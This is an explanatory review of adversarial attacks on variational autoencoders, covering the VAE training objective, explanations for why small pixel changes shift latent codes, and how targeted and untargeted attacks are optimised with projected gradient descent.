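# Adversarial attacks on variational autoencoders: small input changes that distort the reconstruction

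## How a variational autoencoder rebuilds an image, and what counts as an attack on it

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image into a short vector of numbers, called its latent code. The decoder turns the code back into an image, called the reconstruction, which normally looks much like the input. An adversarial attack on a VAE changes the input slightly, in a carefully chosen way, so that it looks the same to a person but its reconstruction is badly wrong or shows something else. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) and *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) described the first such attacks at about the same time. The idea came from work on image classifiers, where researchers had known since 2013 that nearly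 invisible changes can make a network mislabel a picture.

### From image to code and back

An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to a single point in the latent space, the space of all possible codes. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) replaced the point with a probability distribution. Given an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes z, written q(z | x). It is called the approximate posterior because it approximates the exact distribution of the codes that could have produced x, which would take too much computation to calculate.

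To get a code z, the program draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and sets z = μ + σε, coordinate by coordinate. The decoder maps z to a value for every pixel, and the reconstruction is these values displayed as an image. Formally, the decoder outputs a distribution over images, and for pure black-and-white images each value is the probability that the pixel is white. The noise makes each reconstruction of the same image slightly different, so Tabacof and colleagues averaged 100 samples for each measurement.

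Keeping the noise separate leaves an unbroken chain of derivatives from the input pixels to the output pixels. Training requires these derivatives to adjust the weights of the two networks, and an attacker needs them to adjust the input pixels.

A VAE compresses images heavily. Tabacof and colleagues, for example, used codes of 20 numbers for images of 784 pixels. The VAE encodes every image in a single pass through the same network. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) contrasts this with older methods, which ran a separate optimisation to fit a distribution to each data point. The single pass saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't check whether the resulting distribution suits the image.

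### The training objective

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the dataset:

E log p(x | z) − beta · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and E is the average over codes z drawn from the approximate posterior. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution that the codes should resemble, usually a standard Gaussian. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so the divergence from q to p generally differs from the divergence from p to q.

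The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. It is large when the decoder assigns high probability to an image given codes drawn for that image. The encoder can raise it by placing different images far apart in the latent space and keeping σ small, so that the noise does not make their codes overlap.

The KL term is a penalty that opposes the reconstruction term. For Gaussians, each coordinate of the code contributes exactly ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which carries fairly precise information about the image, contributes about 3.8. The objective therefore favors codes that look like draws from the prior, unless encoding information about the image improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

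The constant beta sets the relative weight of the two terms. With beta = 1, the model is the ordinary VAE, and the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the image. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the beta-VAE, which makes beta adjustable. They wanted codes whose separate coordinates capture separate features of a picture, such as the angle of a face or the style of its hair. For this they used values well above 1, including 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They acknowledged that a high beta loses fine detail, because it limits how much information passes between the networks. Beta also matters for attacks, since later researchers adjusted it to control robustness.

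### The images and the distances

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST, which LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a replacement built from product photographs on the website of the clothing retailer Zalando. It has ten classes: T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Each dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all grey and 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), so a program written for one runs on the other. The garments are harder to tell apart than the digits. The best classifier that Xiao and colleagues tried on them got 89.7 percent right, against 97.3 percent for the same classifier on the digits. Presumably it is also harder to notice an attack that turns a pullover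 into a coat than one that turns a 3 into an 8. Several of the attack studies also use colour pictures, mostly the house numbers of SVHN and the celebrity faces of CelebA.

A perturbation, the change an attacker adds to an image, is an array with one number per pixel. Its size depends on the pixel scale and on the norm, the rule for reducing those numbers to one, so a stated size means little without both. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a 784-pixel image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1, and would look like a faint change of tone. Turning ten black pixels white gives a similar L2 norm, 3.2, but an L-infinity norm of 1, and would look like ten white specks.

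### Two conditions

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, define an attack in the usual formal way. The attacked image is the original plus a perturbation. The first condition is that the altered input stays close to the original, so the norm of the perturbation may not exceed a fixed number, the attack radius. The radius is a proxy for whether a person would take the two for the same picture, and it can be a poor one.

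The second condition is that the reconstruction of the altered image is far from the reconstruction of the original. A change must meet both conditions to count as an attack. If someone draws a bar across a 1 until it becomes a 7, and the VAE returns a 7, the model has reconstructed its input correctly. The second condition compares two reconstructions because a VAE loses some detail on every image, and a comparison with the original input would count that loss as damage from the attack.

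An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Success is harder to define for a VAE because it outputs a whole image, which can be slightly off, smeared, halfway to another digit or entirely replaced. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, state that "there is no sharp criterion for success" here. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), which concerns networks that rebuild medical scans, makes the same point about models that generate images, and notes that researchers usually fall back on a score of similarity to a reference image. An attacker who needs only one success can look at the candidates and pick the best, as Kos and colleagues remark, but comparing models requires a numerical measure.

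The missing threshold also affects how to interpret the earliest finding in the field. Tabacof and colleagues reported in 2016 that autoencoders were much harder to attack than classifiers. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and moving a reconstruction closer to the attacker's chosen picture required a roughly proportional amount of extra distortion. Classifiers seemed to flip suddenly from one label to another, but the group found the same proportional trade-off in their raw scores, before the last layer converts them into probabilities. Part of the contrast therefore came from the way a classifier reports its answer. Another part may come from weak attacks. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that standard attacks on autoencoders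 often stall before they reach the worst perturbation, which makes the models look more robust than they are.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack only has to change the reconstruction, in any direction. A targeted attack has to make it resemble a particular image that the attacker has picked. Write f for the part of the model that the attacker works on (the encoder alone, or encoder and decoder together), η for the perturbation and Δ for some measure of difference. In the notation of Kuzina and colleagues, slightly simplified, the two problems are:

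- untargeted: choose η to maximise Δ( f(x + η), f(x) )
- targeted: choose η to minimise Δ( f(x + η), f(target) )

In both cases, η must stay within the attack radius. Some papers call the targeted version supervised and the untargeted version unsupervised, but these terms don't refer to whether the VAE was trained with labels.

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because the reconstruction must resemble a chosen target, not just be distorted. The target can belong to the same class as the original image. Kos and colleagues point out that a forger might want the same digits back in different handwriting.

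Early targeted attacks included a penalty for large perturbations in the quantity they minimised, rather than fixing a radius, so the final size of the perturbation varied from image to image. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) replaced the penalty with a hard limit to make comparisons more consistent.

### What the attacker knows

Nearly all of this work assumes a white-box attacker, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* as one with complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs. The white-box attacker can read the weights but does not change them. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues hold the weights constant and vary only the input.

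This assumption is generous to the attacker, but a test of robustness should use the strongest opponent available. VAEs are also often shared. For example, anyone who compresses images with one must give the decoder to whoever opens them.

The assumption is less clear-cut when the model has a defence. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, give the attacker the trained encoder and decoder, which is everything there is to know. Kuzina and colleagues give the attacker the encoder but let the defender add components that the attacker cannot see. This favours the defender, so results from this setup are weaker evidence about an attacker who has also studied the defence.

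### The sender and the receiver

Kos and colleagues give an example of why someone might attack a VAE. Two people exchange pictures over a network, and to save bandwidth they share a VAE and transmit only the codes. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but no control over the data sent between them. The sender likes to share pictures of kittens, so the attacker posts a kitten picture, perturbed for the attack, on a web page. The sender sees a kitten, compresses the picture and sends the code. The receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

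If a system stores images as codes and decodes them later, the sender and receiver can be the same person at different times. Kos and colleagues also imagine a surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it, so the analysis would run on footage the attacker has manipulated. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission. These cases were hypothetical at the time and motivated by research prototypes of neural compression. Neither group attacked a deployed system.

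Unlike the attacker in the kitten story, the attacker in Lu and Chen's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) alters the code directly, by tapping the channel between encoder and decoder. This attacker needs access to the codes and the decoder's outputs, but no knowledge of the encoder, and the limit applies to the change in the code. The sender has no altered picture to inspect, so the first condition above does not apply. Which models are more robust may also depend on the kind of attack. Lu and Chen found autoencoders with deterministic codes more robust than VAEs against tampering with the code, whereas Tabacof and colleagues had found VAEs slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders against changes to the input. The experiments used different models, so this is only a hint, but it is reason enough not to assume that results from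 one setting hold in the other.

The term "latent space attack" can be confusing. Many papers use it for a perturbation of the input image chosen for its effect on the latent code. Such an attack changes pixels, so it is an attack on the input.

### Other uses at stake

Attacks on reconstruction also affect applications other than compression. Kuzina and colleagues mention anomaly detection, where a system may flag an input because the model rebuilds it badly, so an attacker who can steer the reconstruction can interfere with detection. Some detectors of AI-generated images use the opposite rule and label a picture fake if the autoencoder of a known image generator rebuilds it almost perfectly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes perturbations that spoil the reconstruction, so the detector misses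 the fake. The person who generated the picture already has the autoencoder, so they have white-box access to it.

Other systems skip decoding and train a classifier on the latent codes, which are compact and often easier to classify than raw pixels. A perturbation that moves the code can then change the predicted class, so there is again a clear test of whether the attack succeeded. Kuzina and colleagues measure the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after the attack.

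## Why a small input change can move the latent code far

An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly so that a VAE's encoder gives it a code far from the original's, and the decoder turns that code into the wrong picture. Researchers have offered three explanations for why this works. The first is that the latent space has empty regions, where training doesn't constrain the decoder's output. The second is that an encoder with very little noise can place the codes of similar images far apart without making the reconstruction worse. The third is that the encoder mistakenly gives altered images codes that fit them badly. These explanations overlap, and much of the evidence fits more than one.

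### One image, many codes

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a VAE whose code has only two numbers, so each image's code can be plotted as a point on a plane. For each of several targets, they searched for a perturbation that gave the same starting image the target's code. The codes of the perturbed copies were widely separated. In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues made a similar plot for untargeted attacks, where each perturbation only had to make the code as different as possible, and the copies of one image again ended up far apart. In the 2021 experiments, untargeted searches from different starting points also found different perturbations of the same image, so the weakness isn't confined to a single direction.

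A code of two numbers may exaggerate the problem, since every kind of image has to share one small plane. But in the targeted version, the encoder gave each perturbed image the code of a real picture, so the decoder was correctly decoding an ordinary code that was wrong for that image.

To a first approximation, a small perturbation η moves the mean of the code by Jη, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each pixel. In this approximation, a model with 784 pixels and 20 code coordinates has at least 764 independent directions of pixel change that don't move the code. Random noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions, so on average at most 2.6 percent of its squared norm lies in the directions that do move the code, whereas an attacker puts the whole perturbation in those directions.

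The directions that do move the code also differ in how far they move it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues note that training can make some of a network's singular values (its stretch factors in different directions) very large and others close to zero. Latent distortion is this unevenness in the encoder, which lets some small input changes move the code very far. Khan and Storkey measure it with the pullback metric, a matrix built from the encoder's derivatives.

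The encoder outputs a standard deviation as well as a mean, so an attack could also work by changing the amount of noise. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked 25 images per model and let the perturbation affect the mean alone, the standard deviation alone, or both. Most of the damage came from changes to the mean. Their perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 10, which is enough to shift every pixel of a digit by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result may not carry over exactly to changes too small for a person to notice.

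### Empty regions in the latent space

Khan and Storkey trace latent distortion to a conflict inside the training objective. For one image, the KL term is the average of log q(z | x) − log p(z) over codes drawn for that image. With beta = 1, averaging over the whole dataset and collecting the parts gives an objective of three terms:

− reconstruction error − cross-entropy of q(z) with the prior + average entropy of q(z | x)

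Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior, the average of the approximate posteriors over the dataset. The entropy term pushes σ up, while the reconstruction term pushes it down. The cross-entropy is high when codes fall where the prior density is low. For a standard Gaussian prior, it equals half the average squared length of the codes plus a constant, so minimising it pulls every code towards the origin.

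The encoder cannot fully satisfy all three terms. Good reconstruction needs narrow, separate distributions, which don't combine into the smooth Gaussian of the prior. This mismatch, called the posterior-prior gap, leaves regions of the latent space with few or no codes. Training runs the decoder only on codes drawn for training images, so the objective doesn't constrain the decoder's output in empty regions.

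The objective also penalises empty regions only weakly. The averaged KL term includes the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. If the codes followed the shape of the prior over half of its probability mass and left the other half empty, this divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. In the Fashion-MNIST model that Kuzina and colleagues trained in 2021 with beta = 1, the whole KL term averaged 15.1. A reconstruction gain of 0.69, less than a twentieth of that average, would offset the penalty for leaving half of the prior empty.

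Khan and Storkey conclude that a small input change can push a code out of a dense region into an empty one, where the output is arbitrary. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* offers a similar intuition, that the largest change in the code comes from leaving the set of realistic images, which makes the image harder to reconstruct.

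The gap explains why the decoder fails on an unusual code, but not why the encoder produces one. Even an exact match between the aggregate posterior and the prior doesn't limit the encoder's sensitivity. We could cut one latent coordinate of such a VAE into thin slices of equal probability, shuffle the slices, stretch each to fit its new place, and let the decoder undo the shuffle. The aggregate posterior would stay the same, but images that used to be neighbours would now have distant codes. The gap also doesn't explain a targeted attack that lands on the code of a real picture, as in the two-dimensional example.

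Khan and Storkey's experiments don't isolate the effect of the gap. They found that a step of a given size along the encoder's most sensitive direction moved the code much further when beta was small. A small beta does widen the gap, but Camuto and Willetts (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, showed that a larger beta, which gives the KL term more weight, also makes both networks smoother and tends to increase the encoder's noise. Khan and Storkey also trained models on blends of image pairs to fill the empty regions, but the penalty they added for this also pushes the encoder to vary evenly between the two images, so any benefit could come from either effect.

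### Codes as entries in a lookup table

In the shuffled model, the decoder could undo the shuffle perfectly only because the codes contained no noise. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) build their explanation on this extreme case in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. If the encoder adds almost no noise, each training image has practically one code, and the decoder only has to return the right image for each code. If the networks are powerful enough, the model can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring entries are unrelated. A small pixel change could then lead to a distant code, and a small change in the code could lead to a different picture. Narrow distributions also leave space between them, so on this account the empty regions in the aggregate posterior are largely a result of too little noise.

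Encoder noise limits how steep the decoder can be, because a steep decoder turns that noise into reconstruction error. If g(z) is the decoder's output for one pixel as a function of one code coordinate z = μ + σε, the noise changes the output by roughly g′(μ)σε. This adds about σ²g′(μ)² to the expected squared error. For a slope of 1, the added error is 0.0001 when σ = 0.01 and 0.25 when σ = 0.5. To keep the error low when σ is large, the decoder has to produce similar images from nearby codes.

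Camuto and Willetts observed this effect in VAEs with a single code coordinate, which they trained on a wave-shaped curve with σ fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. As σ grew, the reconstructed curve lost its rapid variation. When they did the same with celebrity faces, fixing σ at 1 and then at 2, the reconstructions lost fine detail and looked more alike.

That supports the argument for the decoder. The argument is harder to apply to the encoder. Noise forces similar codes to produce similar images, but protection against pixel changes also requires similar images to receive similar codes. Camuto and Willetts acknowledge that the encoder's noise affects the encoder's smoothness only indirectly. They had to add noise to the input images during training to control that smoothness properly.

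Comparisons with noiseless models give mixed support. Tabacof and colleagues found that VAEs were slightly more resistant to altered inputs, which fits the lookup-table argument. Lu and Chen found that VAEs were less resistant to tampering with the code, which is the opposite of what we would expect, since noise in training should have made the VAE's decoder less steep. Their result isn't a clear refutation, however, because they limit the tampering to a fixed distance, and a model whose codes lie further apart would pass such a test more easily.

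### An encoder that picks the wrong code

Two similar images can have distant codes without harm if both codes decode to the right picture. The damage occurs only when the altered image's code decodes to something that doesn't look like that image. In that case, the original image's code would have been a better output for the encoder, because it decodes to nearly the right picture.

Kuzina and colleagues made this idea precise in 2022 using the true posterior p(z | x), the distribution the encoder is supposed to approximate. It is proportional to p(x | z)p(z), so a code has a high posterior density if the decoder gives the image a high probability from that code and the code isn't too unusual under the prior. They hypothesize that the code of an attacked image lands where the true posterior has little mass.

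They support it with a lemma about how far the true posterior itself moves under attack:

KL( p(z | x) ‖ p(z | x + η) ) = o(‖η‖)

As the perturbation η approaches zero, the divergence between the two true posteriors shrinks even faster. The proof expands log p(z | x + η) in powers of η. The first-order term depends on the gradient of log p(z | x) with respect to the image, averaged over the posterior. This average is zero because the probabilities of all codes add to 1 for every image, so any increase for some codes means an equal decrease for others. This leaves only higher-order terms. The argument assumes that log p(z | x) is twice differentiable in the image and that its second derivatives are bounded on average.

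If the true posterior hardly moves while the encoder's output jumps, the encoder must be at fault. But the lemma covers only vanishingly small perturbations, as Kuzina and colleagues point out. Suppose the true posterior were a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and its mean moved by 5 per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of 0.001 would give a divergence of 0.00125, and one of 0.1 would give 12.5. Both values are consistent with the lemma. The attacks in the paper allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1, which for an MNIST digit means an L2 norm of up to 2.8. The true posterior might move far under a perturbation that large.

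Kuzina and colleagues therefore also tested the hypothesis empirically, with 500 attacks on an MNIST model. Writing z for the original's code and z′ for the attacked image's code, they computed the log posterior ratio:

log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log p(x | z′) − log p(z′)

The true posterior contains a constant that is impractical to calculate, but it cancels in the ratio. A high ratio means that z′ is a much less probable code for the original image than z is. Each attacked code was then moved with 500 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search that favours codes with high posterior density, and the ratio was recomputed. The ratios shifted towards lower values. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.029.

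The high ratios before the correction are not very informative, because p(x | z′) measures how well the attacked code reconstructs the original image, and a successful attack makes this low by definition. The shift is more informative, because the search used only the attacked image but found codes that were more probable for the original. This suggests that good codes for the attacked image still existed and that the encoder did not output them.

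But the shift appears modest. If each histogram holds 500 values, a p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a maximum difference of about 9 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. The evidence is also weaker than it would be from attacks on 500 different images, since the paper's usual procedure was to attack each of 50 images ten times.

The correction also improved the attacked reconstructions, which suggests that encoder error causes some of the damage. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, they rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on MNIST, but only from 0.59 to 0.66 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Encoder error may account for less of the damage on clothing, or the search may not have found the better codes.

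The posterior-prior gap remains a possible explanation. A code with little posterior mass may lie in an empty region or among the codes of another image, and the log ratio is high in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring the density of the aggregate posterior at the attacked codes. The prior density p(z) cannot be used instead, because a region can be empty even where the prior is high.

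### Encoder sensitivity and decoder sensitivity

The distance the latent code moves is a poor predictor of how badly the reconstruction is distorted. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues write the Jacobian of the whole model as the decoder's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's. So, to a first approximation, a perturbation seriously distorts the reconstruction only if the encoder turns it into a code change that the decoder is sensitive to.

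A latent coordinate that carries no information about the image, with σ close to 1, was pure noise during training, so training made the decoder insensitive to it. A perturbation that moves its mean by 3 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. By contrast, the decoder may depend heavily on a coordinate with σ = 0.01. If moving that coordinate changes the output by an L2 norm of 100 per unit, a move of 0.05 changes the picture by 5, which is equivalent to shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.18.

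An attacker who maximised only the distance between codes would choose the first move and fail to distort the reconstruction. Measuring the move relative to the encoder's noise helps. If σ stays the same, the KL divergence between the old and new approximate posteriors is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which is 4.5 for the harmless move and 12.5 for the damaging one. This is still only a proxy, since a small σ doesn't guarantee that the decoder is steep.

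Attacks that change the latent code directly, such as Lu and Chen's, bypass the encoder, so they test only the later stages. *LatentPoison* (2017) reported that minimal changes to the code could flip the predicted class, although the classifier's own sensitivity may contribute to this effect. These results don't show whether an attacker who can alter only pixels could produce the same changes in the code.

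In a supplement, Khan and Storkey tried to combine the two kinds of sensitivity by weighting each movement of the code according to the decoder's response to it. They found a larger maximum stretch than with unweighted distances between codes, and they take this to mean that the latent space is locally curved. But the weighted figure measures change in the output rather than in the code, so the increase doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from the decoder.

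Kuzina and colleagues encountered the same difficulty on Fashion-MNIST in 2021. As they raised beta, their attacks moved the codes less, as measured by a symmetric version of the KL divergence, but the attacked reconstructions remained closer to the targets than to the originals. Closer packing of the codes is a more plausible explanation than a steeper decoder, because Camuto and Willetts found that a higher beta makes the decoder smoother. The average KL term fell from 15.1 at beta = 1 to 3.9 at beta = 10, so the codes carried less information to tell images apart. A shorter move was probably enough to reach the code of another garment.

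## Finding a perturbation by optimisation

An attacker who has a VAE's weights can calculate how changing each pixel affects any quantity inside the model, and can therefore find a perturbation by optimisation. The attacker chooses an objective, which is the quantity to raise or lower, and a procedure for searching the allowed perturbations. If either choice is poor, the attack is weak and the model looks more robust than it is.

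### What to optimise

In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues listed the attacks previously used on VAEs. An attack can act on the latent codes, on the decoded image, or on a classifier that takes the codes as input. Each has a targeted and an untargeted version. Below, t is the target image, g(z) is the image decoded from code z, h(c, z) is the probability the classifier gives class c, and z′ is a code drawn for the perturbed image x + η. D is some measure of the difference between two distributions.

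- latent, targeted: minimise D( q(z | x + η), q(z | t) )
- latent, untargeted: maximise D( q(z | x + η), q(z | x) )
- output, targeted: minimise ‖ g(z′) − t ‖²
- output, untargeted: maximise ‖ g(z′) − g(z) ‖², where z is a code drawn for x
- classifier, targeted: minimise −log h(target class, z′)
- classifier, untargeted: maximise −log h(original class, z′)

A latent attack needs only the encoder, while an output attack needs both the encoder and the decoder. A classifier attack also needs labelled images to train the classifier.

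The target can vary too. In their output attack, Kos and colleagues compared the attacked reconstruction with the VAE's own reconstruction of t. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with t itself, which usually leaves some error that no perturbation can remove, because the VAE cannot rebuild t exactly. For latent attacks, Kos and colleagues also tried the average code of many target images. An attacker who wants a 7 with a certain slant but has no image of one can average the codes of more slanted and less slanted 7s. On MNIST, an average code worked about as well as the code of a single target image.

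The options for D treat the encoder's means and standard deviations differently. Suppose the perturbed image has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in one coordinate, the comparison image has μ₂ and σ₂, and d = μ₁ − μ₂. The contributions of that coordinate are:

- squared L2 distance between the means: d²
- squared Wasserstein distance: d² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²
- KL divergence: log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + d²)/(2σ₂²) − ½
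- symmetric KL, the average of both directions: ¼(σ₁² + d²)/σ₂² + ¼(σ₂² + d²)/σ₁² − ½

Tabacof and colleagues used the KL divergence, Kos and colleagues used L2, and Kuzina and colleagues used symmetric KL. In the 2022 list, the Wasserstein distance appears only in a training method that generates perturbations to make the encoder more robust to them.

The KL measures divide by the variance, so, as shown earlier, they are less likely than L2 or Wasserstein distances to reward moving a coordinate that the decoder ignores. But symmetric KL can still be large when the reconstruction barely changes. If a perturbation shrinks σ from 0.1 to 0.01 without moving the mean, the symmetric KL is 24.5, the same as if it had moved the mean by 0.7, or seven standard deviations, and left σ at 0.1. Shrinking σ only removes a little noise from the reconstruction, whereas moving the mean that far could change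 the picture completely.

The choice of measure should matter less for a targeted attack, because every measure reaches its minimum when the two distributions are identical. But Tabacof and colleagues found that KL worked better than L2 on their VAEs, while L2 was good enough for autoencoders with deterministic codes. Kuzina and colleagues later compared both directions of KL, symmetric KL and the L2 distance between means, and found that none was consistently best.

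### Attacking the code, the image or a classifier

Results conflict on which part of the model to attack. Tabacof and colleagues reported in 2016 that attacking the output failed, because minimising the distance to the target image only blurred the reconstruction. They attacked the latent code instead, because it is the narrowest point of the model and everything in the reconstruction has to pass through it.

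Working at about the same time, Kos and colleagues got output attacks to work. Their experiments covered ordinary VAEs and VAE-GANs, in which the decoder also trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They reported mainly on the VAE-GAN because its reconstructions were sharper. Codes had 50 numbers for MNIST and 1,024 for the SVHN house numbers. Every attack was targeted and ran for the same number of steps, with these results:

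| Attack | Mean L2 size, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST | Mean L2 size, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |

The output attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack, because each step runs the decoder as well as the encoder. On MNIST, the latent attack also needed the smallest perturbations. But none of the MNIST perturbations was tiny. An L2 norm of 2.96 is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

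The perturbation sizes mean little without the success rates. The classifier attack on SVHN had the smallest perturbations in the table, but Kos and colleagues never found a setting at which it worked. On MNIST, the classifier, which was 98 percent accurate on ordinary codes, assigned nearly every attacked image to the target class, but many of the reconstructions showed something else. When the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions passed as a 4, and most looked like a 5. A classifier only determines which side of a boundary a code falls on, and it can assign high confidence to codes unlike any in the training data. The decoder then turns these codes into poor images.

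On MNIST, Kos and colleagues judged the latent and output attacks equally good, but part of their evidence is questionable. They reported identical success rates for a latent attack and an output attack on all 90 pairs of original and target digit, and attributed the match to the shared target image. Two different objectives are very unlikely to produce 90 identical rates, so one table may be an accidental copy of the other. Their remaining results still show that output attacks can work. When the target was a 0, for example, 97 to 100 percent of the attacked reconstructions passed as a 0.

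On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack, but only about 5 could be mistaken for zeros after the output attack. With the same weight on perturbation size, the output attack produced smaller perturbations (2.36 against 2.80), so the two attacks weren't quite equal in strength, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. The latent attack's success is less clear in a closer look at 12 attacked images. Eleven came back as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could be read either way.

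The order reversed on CelebA faces, where most latent attacks reproduced the target face well, with a mean L2 norm of 9.78, but output attacks did even better, with a norm of 8.98. In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two attacks using an area score and also found that neither was better overall. The output attack was much stronger on DRAW, a VAE that builds its image in repeated steps, while the latent attack was generally stronger on simpler models.

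The choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement about output attacks. Decoders for MNIST usually end with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number a into a pixel value s between 0 and 1. If the target pixel has value v, the derivatives with respect to a are:

- squared error: 2(s − v) · s(1 − s)
- cross-entropy: s − v

If the decoder makes a pixel almost black (s = 0.001) and the target is white (v = 1), the derivative is about −0.002 for squared error and −0.999 for cross-entropy. A squared-error attack therefore gets almost no signal from the pixels that have to change most, and mainly adjusts grey ones, such as those at the edges of strokes. The result could well look like blurring. Kos and colleagues used the VAE's own loss, which includes cross-entropy, while Tabacof and colleagues described theirs only as a distance. The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, since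 it doesn't account for the poor results of output attacks on SVHN.

### Projected gradient descent

When the attack has a fixed radius, the usual search method is projected gradient descent. Here is how it works for an untargeted latent attack with L-infinity radius r, on an image with pixel values from 0 to 1:

1. Run the encoder on the original image x and store the means and standard deviations.
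2. Draw a random starting perturbation η, with every entry between −r and r.
3. Run the encoder on x + η and compute the symmetric KL between its output and the stored distribution.
4. Calculate the gradient of this value with respect to η, which is one derivative per pixel.
5. Take a step by adding the gradient, multiplied by a step size α, to η.
6. Project η back onto the allowed set by cutting every entry above r down to r and raising every entry below −r to −r.
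7. Clip x + η to the range from 0 to 1, and set η to the difference between the result and x.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 a fixed number of times and keep the best η.

A targeted attack uses the target's distribution in step 1 and subtracts the gradient in step 5. Many versions use only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel changes by the same amount.

Suppose r is 0.1, a pixel has value 0.95, and a step raises its entry in η to 0.13. The projection cuts the entry to 0.1. The pixel would then be 1.05, which is above the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the pixel to 1 and the entry to 0.05. Clipping limits the attacker considerably on MNIST, because most pixels are black and can only get lighter.

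With an L2 radius r, the projection multiplies the perturbation η by r/‖η‖ whenever its norm exceeds r, which reduces the norm to r and keeps the direction. Clipping never enlarges an entry of η, so the perturbation stays within the radius afterwards.

Taking several steps matters because the gradient describes the model only near the current input. Kuzina and colleagues used 50 steps per attack in 2022. In 2017, Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted output attack that took a single step along the sign of the gradient. None of the ordinary VAE's reconstructions changed to a different digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did. A single step can be more effective if it follows the encoder's most sensitive direction, which the attacker can calculate from the Jacobian.

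### Why the search needs a random start

An untargeted latent attack can't start from the original image. At η = 0 the two distributions are identical, so their difference is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so the search would never move.

To first order, the squared L2 distance between means is ‖Jη‖², where J is the encoder's Jacobian and η is the perturbation. Its gradient, 2JᵀJη, is nonzero for any η that moves the code, and each step amplifies most the parts of η that lie along sensitive directions. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 1, and the step size is 0.01. Each step multiplies the component along the sensitive direction by 3 and the other by 1.02. After five steps, the components have grown by factors of 243 and 1.1. Even a tiny random start therefore soon points mostly in the sensitive direction, unless a projection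 interrupts the growth.

Kuzina and colleagues (2021) used this approximation as the objective. J doesn't depend on η, so the attacker computes it only once per image. But the approximation ignores how the encoder's sensitivity changes away from x, which matters more as the radius grows.

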